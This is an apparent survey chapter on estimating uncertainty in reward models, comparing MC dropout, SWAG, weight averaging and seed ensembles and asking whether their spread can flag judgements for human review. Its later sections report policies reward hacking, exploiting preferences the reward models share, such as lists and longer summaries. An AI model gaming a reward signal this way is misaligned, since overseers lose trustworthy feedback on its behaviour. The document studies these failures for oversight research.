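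Dropout defines a family of this kind. Each draw from q sets random columns of a trained weight matrix to zero, which has the same effect as switching off the units that feed those columns. Gal and Ghahramani estimate the first term with one random mask per example, which gives the ordinary dropout training loss. The second term is approximately a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which developers already use as weight decay. On this view, anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay is already doing approximate Bayesian inference, and each masked pass at prediction time uses a sample from q. The distribution q approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, and a deep one stacks several in layers.

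In early tests on ten standard regression datasets, dropout assigned higher probability to the test data than two specialised Bayesian methods did, although the test data came from random splits of the same datasets. Gal and Ghahramani also rotated an image of the digit 1 until a network classified it as a 5. The network's scores for the competing digits overlapped widely across dropout masks, and the researchers suggested that a model should ask a person for the label in such cases.

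### More data, same spread

Consider one feature that adds wx points to a score on average. When the mask keeps it, it adds wx/(1 − p), and otherwise it adds nothing. The standard deviation across masks is therefore

|wx| × √(p/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1 and wx = 2, the feature adds 2.22 points in nine passes out of ten and zero in the tenth, so the spread is 0.67. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. For comparison, suppose wx is the gap between two styles of answer and every comparison bears on it:

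| Comparisons | Posterior standard deviation | Dropout spread |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0031 | 0.67 |

A real network can reduce the spread by dividing the two points among many units. If 100 units contribute equally, the spread falls to 0.067. But the spread then depends on the network's width and on how training distributes the weights, and no amount of further evidence would bring it to zero.

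Ian Osband objected in a 2016 note that dropout measures risk, meaning aleatoric uncertainty, rather than epistemic uncertainty. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a simple version of this point. The dropout loss is an average over the data, so copying every example leaves the loss, the trained weights and the distribution of masks unchanged. An agent that uses dropout as its posterior is therefore equally uncertain whether it has seen a set of observations once or a thousand times.

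They concede that the lemma is somewhat contrived. It also assumes that the weight decay stays fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation divides it by the number of examples. Following that derivation would change the weights slightly as data accumulate, but the masks would stay just as random.

In a reinforcement-learning experiment by Gal and Ghahramani, an agent moved around a small simulated world, choosing each action from a single pass through its value network with a random dropout mask. It reached an average reward of 1 within 25 batches of training, while a standard agent took 175. After about 1,000 batches, the dropout agent seemed to stop improving, which Gal and Ghahramani attribute to the random moves it was still making.

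### Tuning or learning the dropout rate

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a fixed rate is a problem. With p fixed, a network can reduce its uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, but it needs those weights to fit the data. Their solution is to learn p by gradient descent along with everything else. For a layer with K units and N training examples, the loss gains the term

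−(K/N) × H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

This term pulls p towards 0.5, and the pull weakens as N grows. The rest of the loss pushes p towards 0, because masks make the fit worse. Since an on-off mask has no useful gradient with respect to p, training uses a smooth approximation whose values lie mostly near 0 or 1.

They tested this on points scattered around a straight line. The learned rates were near 0.5 with 10 points and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, so the rate responds only weakly to the amount of data. Lowering p from 0.5 to 0.2 only halves √(p/(1 − p)), whereas the posterior for a straight line would become about 32 times narrower with 1,000 times as much data. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's doctoral thesis, plots the spread itself in a similar experiment, where it also falls by roughly half.

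The chapter proves that in linear regression the best dropout rate reaches zero with unlimited data, so q shrinks to a point as a posterior should. Osband and colleagues reply that learning the rate doesn't guarantee how quickly the approximation improves or how close it is to exact inference. The learned rate can also be a bad one. At one assumed noise level in *Deep Insights*, p = 0.5 scored better on the variational objective than no dropout but gave worse predictions on test data. The conflict disappeared with a thousand times as much data.

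A more direct approach is to choose the rate that performs best on held-out examples. *Calibration of Model Uncertainty for Dropout Variational Inference* (2020) suggests doing this after training, for a variant of dropout that multiplies units by Gaussian noise. Someone with spare preference data could do the same for a reward model. The spread would then be about the right size on average for comparisons like the held-out ones, but not necessarily for the answers a policy learns to produce.

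Changing the dropout rate also rescales every spread in a layer by the same factor, so like the step size in SGD, it can correct the overall width but not the shape. If the common and rare features from the SGD example each added two points to a score, dropout would give both the same spread, although the posterior is ten times wider for the rare one. The error is worse if a feature never differed in training and weight decay has shrunk its weight to zero, because dropout then gives it no spread even though the raters' choices contain no information about it.

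### What the masks can represent

*Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, 2021) examines the distribution q that the masks define. If each of P weights can be on or off, q places all its probability on 2^P possible networks. The paper's example is fitting a curve made of ten fixed bumps, a problem whose posterior is exactly Gaussian. Dropout produced 1,024 curves, none of them the true one, so the true curve had zero probability and the KL divergence from the posterior was infinite. Gaussian approximations had divergences between 0.8 and 4.2.

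The infinite divergence is less serious than it seems, because any finite set of networks has the same defect, including an ensemble. The position of the points is a bigger problem. Every point is the same trained weights with some set to zero, so q has many separate peaks even when the true posterior has one. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that dropout actually changes the model, by giving each weight a switch that is on or off with a fixed prior probability. The method samples the switches from that prior and never updates it using the data. Osband's objection is similar.

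The derivation also has a formal gap. *Variational Bayesian Dropout Pitfalls and Fixes*, a 2018 paper that Ghahramani co-wrote, points out that the variational objective is ill-defined because q consists of isolated points while the true posterior is spread over a continuum. Gal and Ghahramani had replaced each point with a very narrow Gaussian, but *Deep Insights* shows that the resulting bound diverges as the Gaussians narrow. The chapter makes the mathematics consistent by using a discrete prior that leaves the gradients for the weights unchanged, but this does not make the spread more accurate.

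### A gap in the training data

A trigger needs uncertainty to rise where the training data are missing. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested this on problems small enough to check. In one dimension, they sampled 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve between −1.3 and 1.3, leaving out everything between −0.5 and 0.5. They fitted a network with two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15, and compared it with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a form of HMC.

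The Gaussian process and the sampled network both became less certain inside the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout spread stayed about the same everywhere. When the researchers raised the noise in the data from 0.05 to 0.2, the dropout spread grew by about the same amount everywhere. Four training runs with different seeds produced different curves, with mean squared errors from 0.14 to 0.33, but all had the same flat spread.

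Combining the predictions from several seeds gave a more sensible shape, with more uncertainty in the gap and at the edges, because the separately trained networks disagreed most there. Without dropout, the shape was even closer to that of the Bayesian methods, so the useful information evidently came from the seeds rather than the masks.

The two-dimensional test used a surface with ripples in a circular region that was left out of the training data. The dropout network was trained on 10,000 points and the Gaussian process on 500, so that both fitted the training region about equally well. The Gaussian process was more uncertain inside the hole. The dropout network made large errors there, but its uncertainty was the same as elsewhere, so a trigger based on its spread would have missed them.

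These are toy problems with one fixed dropout rate, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method outright would need further experiments. But there is a mathematical reason to expect a flat spread. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, analyse a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If the masks affect only the output weights, the variance at input x is

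Σ_i Var(w_i) × a_i(x)² + a constant,

where a_i(x) is the output of hidden unit i. Each term in the sum is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl, so the sum is convex too. On a straight line between two points, a convex function never rises above the higher of its two end values. If the spread is small at two clusters of data, it must therefore be small everywhere between them, whatever the dropout rate.

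This is a fault of the approximation, since exact inference in the same kind of network gives more uncertainty in the gap. Foong and colleagues also prove that networks with two hidden layers can in principle have almost any pattern of dropout variance, but in their experiments, variational training of deeper networks could still lead to similar failures. Djupskås and colleagues' networks had two hidden layers, so their failures came from training rather than from limits on what the masks could represent.

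The formula also helps to explain an apparent success. Gal and Ghahramani trained deep ReLU networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and the spread grew as they extrapolated further beyond the data. ReLU outputs can grow without limit as the input moves away from the data, and the spread grows with them. The spread stayed bounded with tanh units, whose outputs level off.

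### Attaching dropout to a reward model

The simplest way to use dropout in a reward model is to mask the internal state z just before the linear scoring layer. With scoring weights w, the spread of the score is

√(p/(1 − p)) × √(Σ_i (w_i z_i)²),

which is the single-weight formula with many features added together.

The dropout method in *RewardUQ* has no separate scoring layer. It uses the implicit reward of a policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which for answer y to prompt x is

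r(x, y) = λ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + λ log Z(x).

Here π is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference model it started from, and λ sets how strongly training penalises departures from the reference. The term in Z(x) is the free constant for the prompt. The method adds a dropout layer just before the final layer, which turns the internal state into token probabilities. Each of K masks gives the answer a different probability, and so a different implicit reward. Training uses the DPO loss, with a random mask for each pair of answers and no mask on the reference model. In *RewardUQ*'s tests, this method's calibration was broadly similar to that of the alternatives.

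An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and its spread can depend on the answer's length. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a mask lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.01. The reward falls by 0.05 for a 50-token answer and by 0.5 for a 500-token answer. If each token gets an independent mask, the errors partly cancel, but an answer ten times as long would still have about three times the spread. A trigger with a fixed threshold might then send long answers to a person just because they are long.

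A dropout mask can also lower the probabilities of both answers in a pair together. This widens the separate intervals for the two answers, just as differing free constants do. Using the same mask for both answers and measuring the spread of the difference in their rewards would avoid this.

A more basic limitation of masking only the last layer is that everything beneath it stays fixed, whereas Gal and Ghahramani's derivation assumes dropout before every layer of weights. No mask can therefore reveal a flaw that the internal features miss. The ten reward models that differed only in their scoring layers had the same limitation.

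Foong and colleagues' argument applies here, however deep the network is. With a linear scoring layer, the variance is a convex function of z, so an answer whose internal state lies midway between those of two familiar kinds of answer cannot have a larger spread than both. Exact Bayesian inference over the scoring layer alone would have the same limitation, because it also treats the features as fixed.

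Masks can remove a feature's contribution to the score but can't reverse it, whereas separately trained scoring layers can give the same feature different weights. If the trained weights add points for length, each mask either keeps those points or removes them. With the earlier numbers, a long-winded reply would gain 2.22 points for its length in 90% of passes and none in the rest, which gives a spread of 0.67. A reply that deserved those points would have the same spread.

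## Averaging weights along the training path

A dropout mask can only switch off parts of one trained network. Weights saved at different points in a training run can differ in other ways, because SGD may raise a weight at one point and lower it at another. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages these saved weights into one network, which gives one score per answer. SWAG also records how the saved weights varied and uses that variation to estimate uncertainty.

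SWA starts from a trained network and continues SGD with a fairly high, constant step size, so that the weights keep moving around a region of low loss. It saves the weights periodically, usually once per pass through the data, and averages them:

θ_SWA = (θ_1 + θ_2 + … + θ_T) / T.

The average is closer to the middle of the region than most of the copies are, so it is often more accurate. But a score of 1.9 from an averaged network comes with no more information about its reliability than the same score from an ordinary network.

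### Fitting a Gaussian to the saved weights

SWAG comes from Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. It adds three steps to SWA:

1. Keep a running average of each weight's square as well as of the weight itself. The average square minus the squared average is the weight's variance. These variances form a diagonal matrix, Σ_diag.
2. For the last K saved copies, store the difference between the copy and the running average at that point. With these differences as the columns of a matrix D, the low-rank covariance is Σ_low-rank = DDᵀ / (K − 1). It records which weights moved together.
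3. At prediction time, draw several sets of weights from a Gaussian with mean θ_SWA and covariance ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank). Run the network with each set, then take the mean and spread of the outputs.

The factor of ½ is there because both matrices already contain the variance of every weight. Sampling never requires the full covariance matrix, since each draw is

θ = θ_SWA + Σ_diag^½ z₁ / √2 + D z₂ / √(2(K − 1)),

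where z₁ has one standard Gaussian number per weight and z₂ has only K. Storage is still a burden. With K = 20, an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs 22 stored copies, or about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

A scoring layer with two weights, one for clarity and one for detail, shows how to get a spread from saved weights. In the first pair of answers, A is one unit clearer and one unit more detailed than B. In the second, A is one unit clearer but one unit less detailed.

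| Saved copy | Weight on clarity | Weight on detail | A's lead, first pair | A's lead, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Average | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |

SWA would give only the last row. For SWAG, each weight has a variance of 0.05 in Σ_diag. If we measure deviations from the final average for simplicity, Σ_low-rank has variances of 0.067 and a covariance of −0.067, because one weight fell whenever the other rose. The standard deviation of A's lead is then 0.22 points for the first pair and 0.43 for the second. The diagonal matrix alone would give 0.32 for both, so the difference between the pairs comes from the low-rank part. SWAG still gives some uncertainty for the first pair, even though A's lead there is the same in all four copies.

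For the second pair, the average lead gives A a 60% chance of winning, and going one standard deviation either side of that lead gives a range of 49% to 70%. Using the lead instead of two separate scores also removes the free constant.

### Why the scale is a setting

The size of SWAG's Gaussian depends on how far SGD moved the weights. As the balance calculation for SGD showed, that distance depends on the step size, batch size and momentum, and does not shrink as the dataset grows. Most implementations therefore include a sampling scale, which multiplies the covariance. In the example, with the raters' choices unchanged, halving the covariance would narrow the range for the second pair to between 52% and 67%, and quadrupling it would widen the range to between 39% and 78%. A trigger that calls for review whenever the range includes 50% would fire at the original covariance but not at half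 of it.

Maddox and colleagues applied Mandt and colleagues' formula for the best step size to several image classifiers. It gave step sizes about ten times larger than those used in practice. They also found that the loss of one trained network curved downwards in some directions, which breaks one of the formula's assumptions. They chose the factor of ½ partly because it gave the best predictions among the values they tried on one classifier.

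Later users have chosen other sampling scales. A 2024 study of language models, discussed below, used 1.0. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026), which tries to detect whether a given text was in a model's training data, adapted the same code and used 2.0. It found that tuning the scale could improve calibration further.

Like a single step size, a single scale can correct the width of the cloud but not its shape. In the earlier SGD example, with a batch size of 64 and a step size of 0.1, the common feature would need a scale of 0.085 and the rare one 8.5. A scale tuned on held-out comparisons would mainly suit the common feature, because the rare one matters in only 1% of them.

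Maddox and colleagues found some useful information in how the saved weights were spread. The weights varied most in directions where the loss tended to rise most slowly, which are the directions the data constrained least. But a training run explores very few of the possible directions, and the researchers expected SWAG to understate the variance in a randomly chosen one.

### What sampling does to confidence

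The usual measure in these experiments is expected calibration error. Researchers group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, Maddox and colleagues measured a calibration error of 4.8% for one network after ordinary training, 6.8% after SWA and 1.1% with SWAG. For a second network, the errors were 10.1%, 7.0% and 5.9%. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a single number fitted on held-out data, lowered the second network's error after SWA from 7.0% to 1.8%.

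When the test photographs came from a different dataset with similar classes, temperature scaling no longer gave good calibration, while SWAG still improved on SWA. *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019) compared SWAG with ordinary training on three networks and three image datasets. SWAG had the lower calibration error in eight of the nine cases.

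Part of this improvement comes from averaging over any spread. Suppose a reward model scores one answer three points above another, which implies a 95% chance that it is preferred. If that lead has a standard deviation of two points across samples, the average probability is 87%. An overconfident network would therefore become better calibrated even if the spread were the same for pairs it ranked correctly and pairs it ranked wrongly. A trigger works only if the spread is larger where the network is wrong, and the evidence for that is weaker. Maddox and colleagues trained a network on five classes of images and measured how well its uncertainty separated them from five unseen classes. SWAG scored 3.31, SWA 1.68 and the ordinary network 3.14, with higher scores meaning better separation.

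The closest published analogue to preference labels is in *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues, 2023). The model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Five people had labelled each test pair, often with different answers. The researchers trained on majority votes, then used cross-entropy to compare the model's probabilities with the split among the annotators. The cross-entropy, which is lower for a closer match, was 0.83 for the ordinary model, 0.75 for SWA and 0.69 for SWAG. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, it was 1.13, 0.90 and 0.80.

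However, matching a split among annotators mainly concerns aleatoric uncertainty, while SWAG is meant to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Lower confidence overall could also explain much of the gain, and Talman and colleagues did not test this by comparing SWAG with temperature scaling.

### SWAG on language-model adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the storage problem by freezing a pretrained network and training only small matrices added to some of its layers. In *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024) fitted SWAG to the LoRA weights of LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, and drew 15 samples for each prediction. They also tested MultiSWA and MultiSWAG, which combine the predictions of five separately trained SWA or SWAG models.

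The table shows models finetuned on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, then tested on that dataset and on unfamiliar law questions. The last column is the probability that a random law question gets a higher uncertainty score than a random science question.

| Method | Accuracy, science | Calibration error, science | Accuracy, law | Calibration error, law | Detection of law questions |
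|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 77.9% | 9.1% | 34.4% | 15.2% | 92% |
| MC dropout | 77.7% | 8.7% | 34.4% | 15.1% | 92% |
| Ensemble of five | 78.0% | 9.0% | 34.0% | 15.8% | 97% |
| SWA | 81.2% | 14.9% | 40.4% | 33.1% | 84% |
| SWAG | 81.9% | 4.8% | 40.1% | 20.1% | 84% |
| MultiSWA | 83.3% | 8.0% | 42.4% | 22.3% | 96% |
| MultiSWAG | 82.8% | 4.7% | 42.5% | 13.9% | 95% |

Averaging the weights (SWA) raised accuracy but made the model more overconfident. Adding Gaussian sampling (SWAG) then cut the calibration error on science questions from 14.9% to 4.8%, with little effect on accuracy. Because their calibration errors were noisy, Onal and colleagues rely more on log loss, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. Log loss on science questions was 0.68 for ordinary LoRA, 1.00 for SWA, 0.60 for SWAG and 0.49 for MultiSWAG. They attribute MultiSWAG's further gains to covering several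 separate regions of low loss that different training runs reach.

SWAG lost its advantage over ordinary LoRA on the law questions, where its calibration error was five points higher. It was also worse at recognising unfamiliar questions in all four datasets tested. On one set of easy school science questions, the detection rate was 78% for ordinary LoRA, 72% for SWAG and 94% for the plain ensemble. Most of the detection ability that a trigger would need came from separate training runs. A developer who chose SWAG for its calibration on familiar questions would therefore get a poorer detector of unfamiliar ones than ordinary LoRA.

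Newer work has mostly used SWAG as a baseline, with mixed results. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026), SWAG lowered a RoBERTa-Large model's calibration error on film-review sentiment from 3.0% to 2.0%, but the result varied widely between runs. In another comparison, SWAG raised the error from 6.9% to 8.9%. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) compared SWAG with a method that randomises the network's attention layers. Over 20 paired runs, the attention method was better calibrated and gave narrower intervals, though its predictions were slightly less accurate. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) applies SWAG only to the router, the component that selects which parts of a network process each token.

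More recent alternatives to SWAG are also poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes results for C-LoRA, another Bayesian adapter method, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. After the model was finetuned on OpenBookQA with C-LoRA, its calibration error was 6.5% on that dataset, 26.5% on chemistry questions and 30.3% on physics questions.

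No published work appears to test SWAG on a reward model trained on preferences. *RewardUQ* compares four other methods, and its survey of earlier work on reward-model uncertainty does not mention SWAG. The evidence for SWAG therefore comes from classifiers and question answering, where the correct labels are much less disputed than in most preference data.

### Averaged reward models

Plain averaging, by contrast, has been tested directly on reward models. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) finetuned several reward models from the same pretrained network, varying the data order, step size and dropout rate. In some experiments they also varied the starting checkpoint. They then averaged the final weights into one model.

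They also tried averaging checkpoints from a single run, but this gave lower accuracy. The early checkpoints were less accurate, and the late ones were too similar to one another. This is discouraging for SWAG on reward models, because SWAG also gets its spread from checkpoints in a single run.

Averaging separate runs works only if the weights between them also perform well. Ramé and colleagues found that this holds for reward models that share a pretrained network, but not for networks trained from scratch. If LoRA runs behave the same way, the five runs in MultiSWAG may lie in different parts of one connected region, rather than in the several basins that Onal and colleagues suggest.

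The WARM experiments used a summarisation task in which a large language model supplied the preference labels. A policy trained against the average of six reward models beat a policy trained against the best single one in 79.4% of comparisons. The same language model judged these comparisons, so they cannot be used to detect errors in its preferences. Ramé and colleagues also scored the policies with a separate, larger reward model. These scores rose at first and later collapsed, a sign of reward hacking. Averaging more models delayed the collapse, but going from six to ten did not raise the peak score.

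They then flipped 25% of the training labels. The averaged model reproduced fewer of the false labels than an ensemble that averaged the models' predictions, and it was more accurate on summaries from new sources. A simplified two-layer model offers an explanation. Suppose each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging predictions gives the feature a weight of p. Averaging weights gives it p², because the feature's strength is averaged in both the layer that detects it and the layer that scores it. Weight averaging therefore nearly removes features that few runs learn, such as those that help to memorise a false label.

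The same calculation shows that averaging weights can make scores more robust without showing when a score is wrong. If a quirk wrongly adds one point to an answer's score in one run out of five, it adds 0.2 points to the average prediction but only 0.04 to the weight-averaged model's score, so averaging the weights removes most of the error. The quirk also gives the separate runs' scores for that answer a standard deviation of 0.4 points, which a trigger could use, but the averaged model doesn't provide this signal. A developer could keep the separate models to measure disagreement, but would have to run each of them on every answer.

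If every run learns to add a point for length, p is 1. The averaged model then also adds the full point, and the separate runs show no disagreement about it. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce this kind of bias.

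## Retraining with different random seeds, and the errors all copies share

A developer who keeps separately trained reward models, instead of averaging their weights, can measure how much they disagree. Such ensembles did well in the image-classifier experiments, but those networks started from independent random weights. Reward models nearly always start from a pretrained language model, and few developers can afford to pretrain several. Most reward-model ensembles are therefore finetune ensembles, whose copies share one pretrained network and differ only in the seed for preference training. In a pretrain ensemble, each copy also has its own pretraining seed.

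### Calibrated probabilities, weak disagreement

Gleave and Irving tested finetune ensembles on human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The full training set had 92,858 comparisons. Their main reward model started from a small Gopher-family language model with 417 million parameters. Each copy got a new random scoring layer and its own bootstrap weighting of the data, and training then adjusted the whole network.

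The preference probabilities were well calibrated, and calibration improved with larger models and more data. But these probabilities combine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Disagreement between copies should isolate the epistemic part.

The researchers first used disagreement to choose which comparisons to learn from, a technique called active learning. At each step the algorithm drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the human label only for the one on which the copies disagreed most, until it had 4,096 labels. Training on these labels did not significantly improve accuracy over training on randomly chosen ones, although it should have if disagreement marks gaps in a model's knowledge. Choosing the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50% did no better.

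That failure had several possible explanations. For example, the comparisons might all have been about equally informative, in which case no selection method could have helped. To test more directly whether disagreement tracks error, Gleave and Irving trained one reward model on all the human data and treated it as an oracle, whose probabilities were correct by definition. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels sampled from the oracle's probabilities. This let them calculate the ensemble's exact error on every pair and compare it with the disagreement between its copies.

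The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with 3 copies and 0.36 with 42. The higher figure corresponds to about 13% of the variance in error. If a trigger sent the 20% of pairs with the most disagreement to a person, that person would see about 37% of the worst fifth of errors, compared with 20% if the pairs were chosen at random. This estimate uses the 0.36 correlation and assumes the two rankings are related as in a bivariate Gaussian.

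Gleave and Irving extrapolated that thousands of copies might be enough, but adding copies may help less than that suggests. For Gaussian scores, a variance estimated from K copies has a relative error of √(2/(K − 1)), which is 100% for 3 copies but only 22% for 42. Much of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 may therefore come from measuring the same disagreement more precisely, and little imprecision remains at 42 copies. The oracle was also a reward model, so any mistake it shared with the ensemble did not count as an error. The correlation with errors as judged by humans could be even lower.

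Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were poor because its copies shared a pretrained model. Most research on ensembles had trained the networks from scratch, and earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games had found that choosing comparisons by how much the ensemble disagreed helped in about three quarters of the tasks. Finetuning needs few labels because it stays close to the pretrained model, which also keeps the copies close to one another. Bootstrapping the data slightly raised the correlation between disagreement and error, but the increase was not statistically significant.

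### Five pretraining seeds and five finetuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues could test that suspicion because they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the seed within each size. They finetuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for every size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that are factually consistent with a source.

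The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution, so an ordinary validation test would give no reason to prefer one over another. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and 69.2% on assistant replies, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

The reward models differed much more in which answers they selected. In best-of-n selection, a policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With 64 summaries to choose from, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% of the time if they did not. Random picks would agree 1.6% of the time.

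The winning summary's score was also inflated, because selection favours answers that the reward model overrates. On average, the selecting model scored its choice at 2.88. Models with the same pretraining seed scored the same summary at 2.63, and models with different pretraining seeds scored it at 2.35. Comparison with same-seed models therefore showed less than half the inflation that comparison with different-seed models did. The different-seed models had also learned from the same human judgements, so the full inflation may have been larger.

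Averaging the scores of five models before selecting an answer improved the results, most of all for pretrain ensembles. The table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the starting policy, for reward models with 3 billion parameters.

| Selector | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
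| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge in these comparisons was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the selectors' errors. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. Single reward models again did worst on both tasks. Pretrain ensembles were significantly better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on assistant replies. These gains come from averaging, which cancels some individual errors, so they do not show that the models disagreed more where they made errors.

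Reinforcement learning pushed the policies further from the training data than selection did, and the reward models disagreed more as it went on, especially those with different pretraining. Yet some of the largest changes in the policies' behaviour exploited preferences that the reward models shared. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists. After reinforcement learning, the proportion reached about 50% for policies trained against three of the five members of a pretrain ensemble, and for the policy trained against the ensemble's average.

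The summarisation policies went wrong in similar ways. On the Reddit task, policies wrote much longer summaries when trained against any single member of the ensemble, and training against the whole ensemble doubled the length, although raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries. Copying from the source also doubled. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter. Every member rewarded short summaries with few numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves less room for error.

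Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to extrapolation. Ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, where the training data lie. Optimisation moves the policy away from that boundary into regions where all the copies may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### Ten scoring layers on one network

Other researchers have reported large disagreement between copies even without separate pretraining. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) used ten reward models to score a correct answer to a question about who created Superman, and the scores varied widely. When they repeated this on four benchmark datasets, the variance of the scores for the preferred answers ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4 in each dataset. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers also varied between models, so differing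 free constants cannot explain all of the disagreement.

The ten models were ten scoring layers on one frozen network, although Gopalan described them as completely independent in a talk also titled *Towards Reliable Alignment* (2024). Banerjee and Gopalan first trained that network, a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, on about 50,000 preference pairs until the loss reached 0.3, then added nine scoring layers to the original one.

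The experiment measured how much the scores varied but didn't test whether they varied more on answers the models misjudged. Mean variance was above 4 both on ordinary chat, where the reward model ranked 95.6% of pairs correctly, and on hard chat questions, where it ranked 44.5% correctly, which is worse than guessing. Sending judgements with a variance above 4 to a person for review would include many correct ones on ordinary chat.

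Seeds also affect some kinds of judgement much more than others. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models trained with five different seeds varied by about 0.011 in overall score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, but by 0.072 on its Ties subset, which tests subtle differences in preference. When the researchers repeated the training with one fixed seed, variation on that subset fell to 0.008, so the seeds had caused most of the original variation.

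### Two features that never separate

A reward model with two features can show how copies come to share an error and how they come to disagree for no good reason. The model scores an answer as w1·f1 + w2·f2, where f1 measures how confident the answer sounds and f2 measures how accurate it is. Suppose that in each of 60,000 training comparisons, one answer leads by one unit on both features, and raters choose it 88% of the time. Its score is higher by w1 + w2, and a probability of 88% corresponds to a lead of two points. The data therefore show that w1 + w2 = 2.

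The training data don't determine how to divide the two points between the weights. Weights of (1, 1) fit as well as (2, 0), which rewards only confidence, or (−1, 3), which penalises confidence. Statisticians call a model underspecified when many settings fit the training data equally well but make different predictions elsewhere.

The exact posterior preserves this doubt. Suppose the two weights have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference w1 − w2 then has a prior variance of 2 and is independent of the sum, so learning the sum doesn't change that variance. Since w1 is half of the sum plus half of the difference, its posterior mean is 1 and its posterior variance is 2/4 = 0.5.

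Now a policy produces an answer with features (3, 0), which sounds very confident but is no more accurate than a plain answer with features (0, 0). Its lead over the plain answer is 3w1, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 × √0.5, or about 2.1. If the lead were known to be exactly 3 points, the confident answer would have a 95% chance of winning, but averaging over the posterior gives 86%. The posterior also provides the kind of warning a trigger needs, an 8% probability that w1 is negative and the confident tone makes the answer worse.

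If all copies start from the same weights, training them with SGD does not produce disagreement that would reveal the error. The two features differ by the same amount in every comparison, so the loss always has the same gradient for both weights. Each update changes them equally, and w1 − w2 keeps its starting value regardless of the batches, their order or the number of steps. The same is true of Adam, because both weights have the same gradient history and get the same step size. If every copy starts at (0, 0), every copy ends at (1, 1) and scores the confident answer 3 points higher.

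Changing the seed adds only the variation in the starting weights. If each starting weight has a standard deviation of s, the copies' scores for the confident answer have a standard deviation of 2.1 × s. With s = 0.02, a common choice for large networks, the scores' standard deviation is 0.04 points, about a fiftieth of the correct spread. Bootstrapping can't supply the missing spread, because no resample contains a comparison that separates the features. It reproduces the small remaining uncertainty about w1 + w2 but doesn't change the spread in w1 − w2.

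With s = 1, the seeds would give exactly the right spread, because the starting weights would be draws from the prior. *RewardUQ* describes a similar practical method that penalises each scoring layer for moving away from its own random starting weights. Ordinary weight decay instead pulls every copy's weights towards zero, which slowly removes the differences between copies. The penalty in *RewardUQ* preserves disagreement, but the size of that disagreement is then chosen before training.

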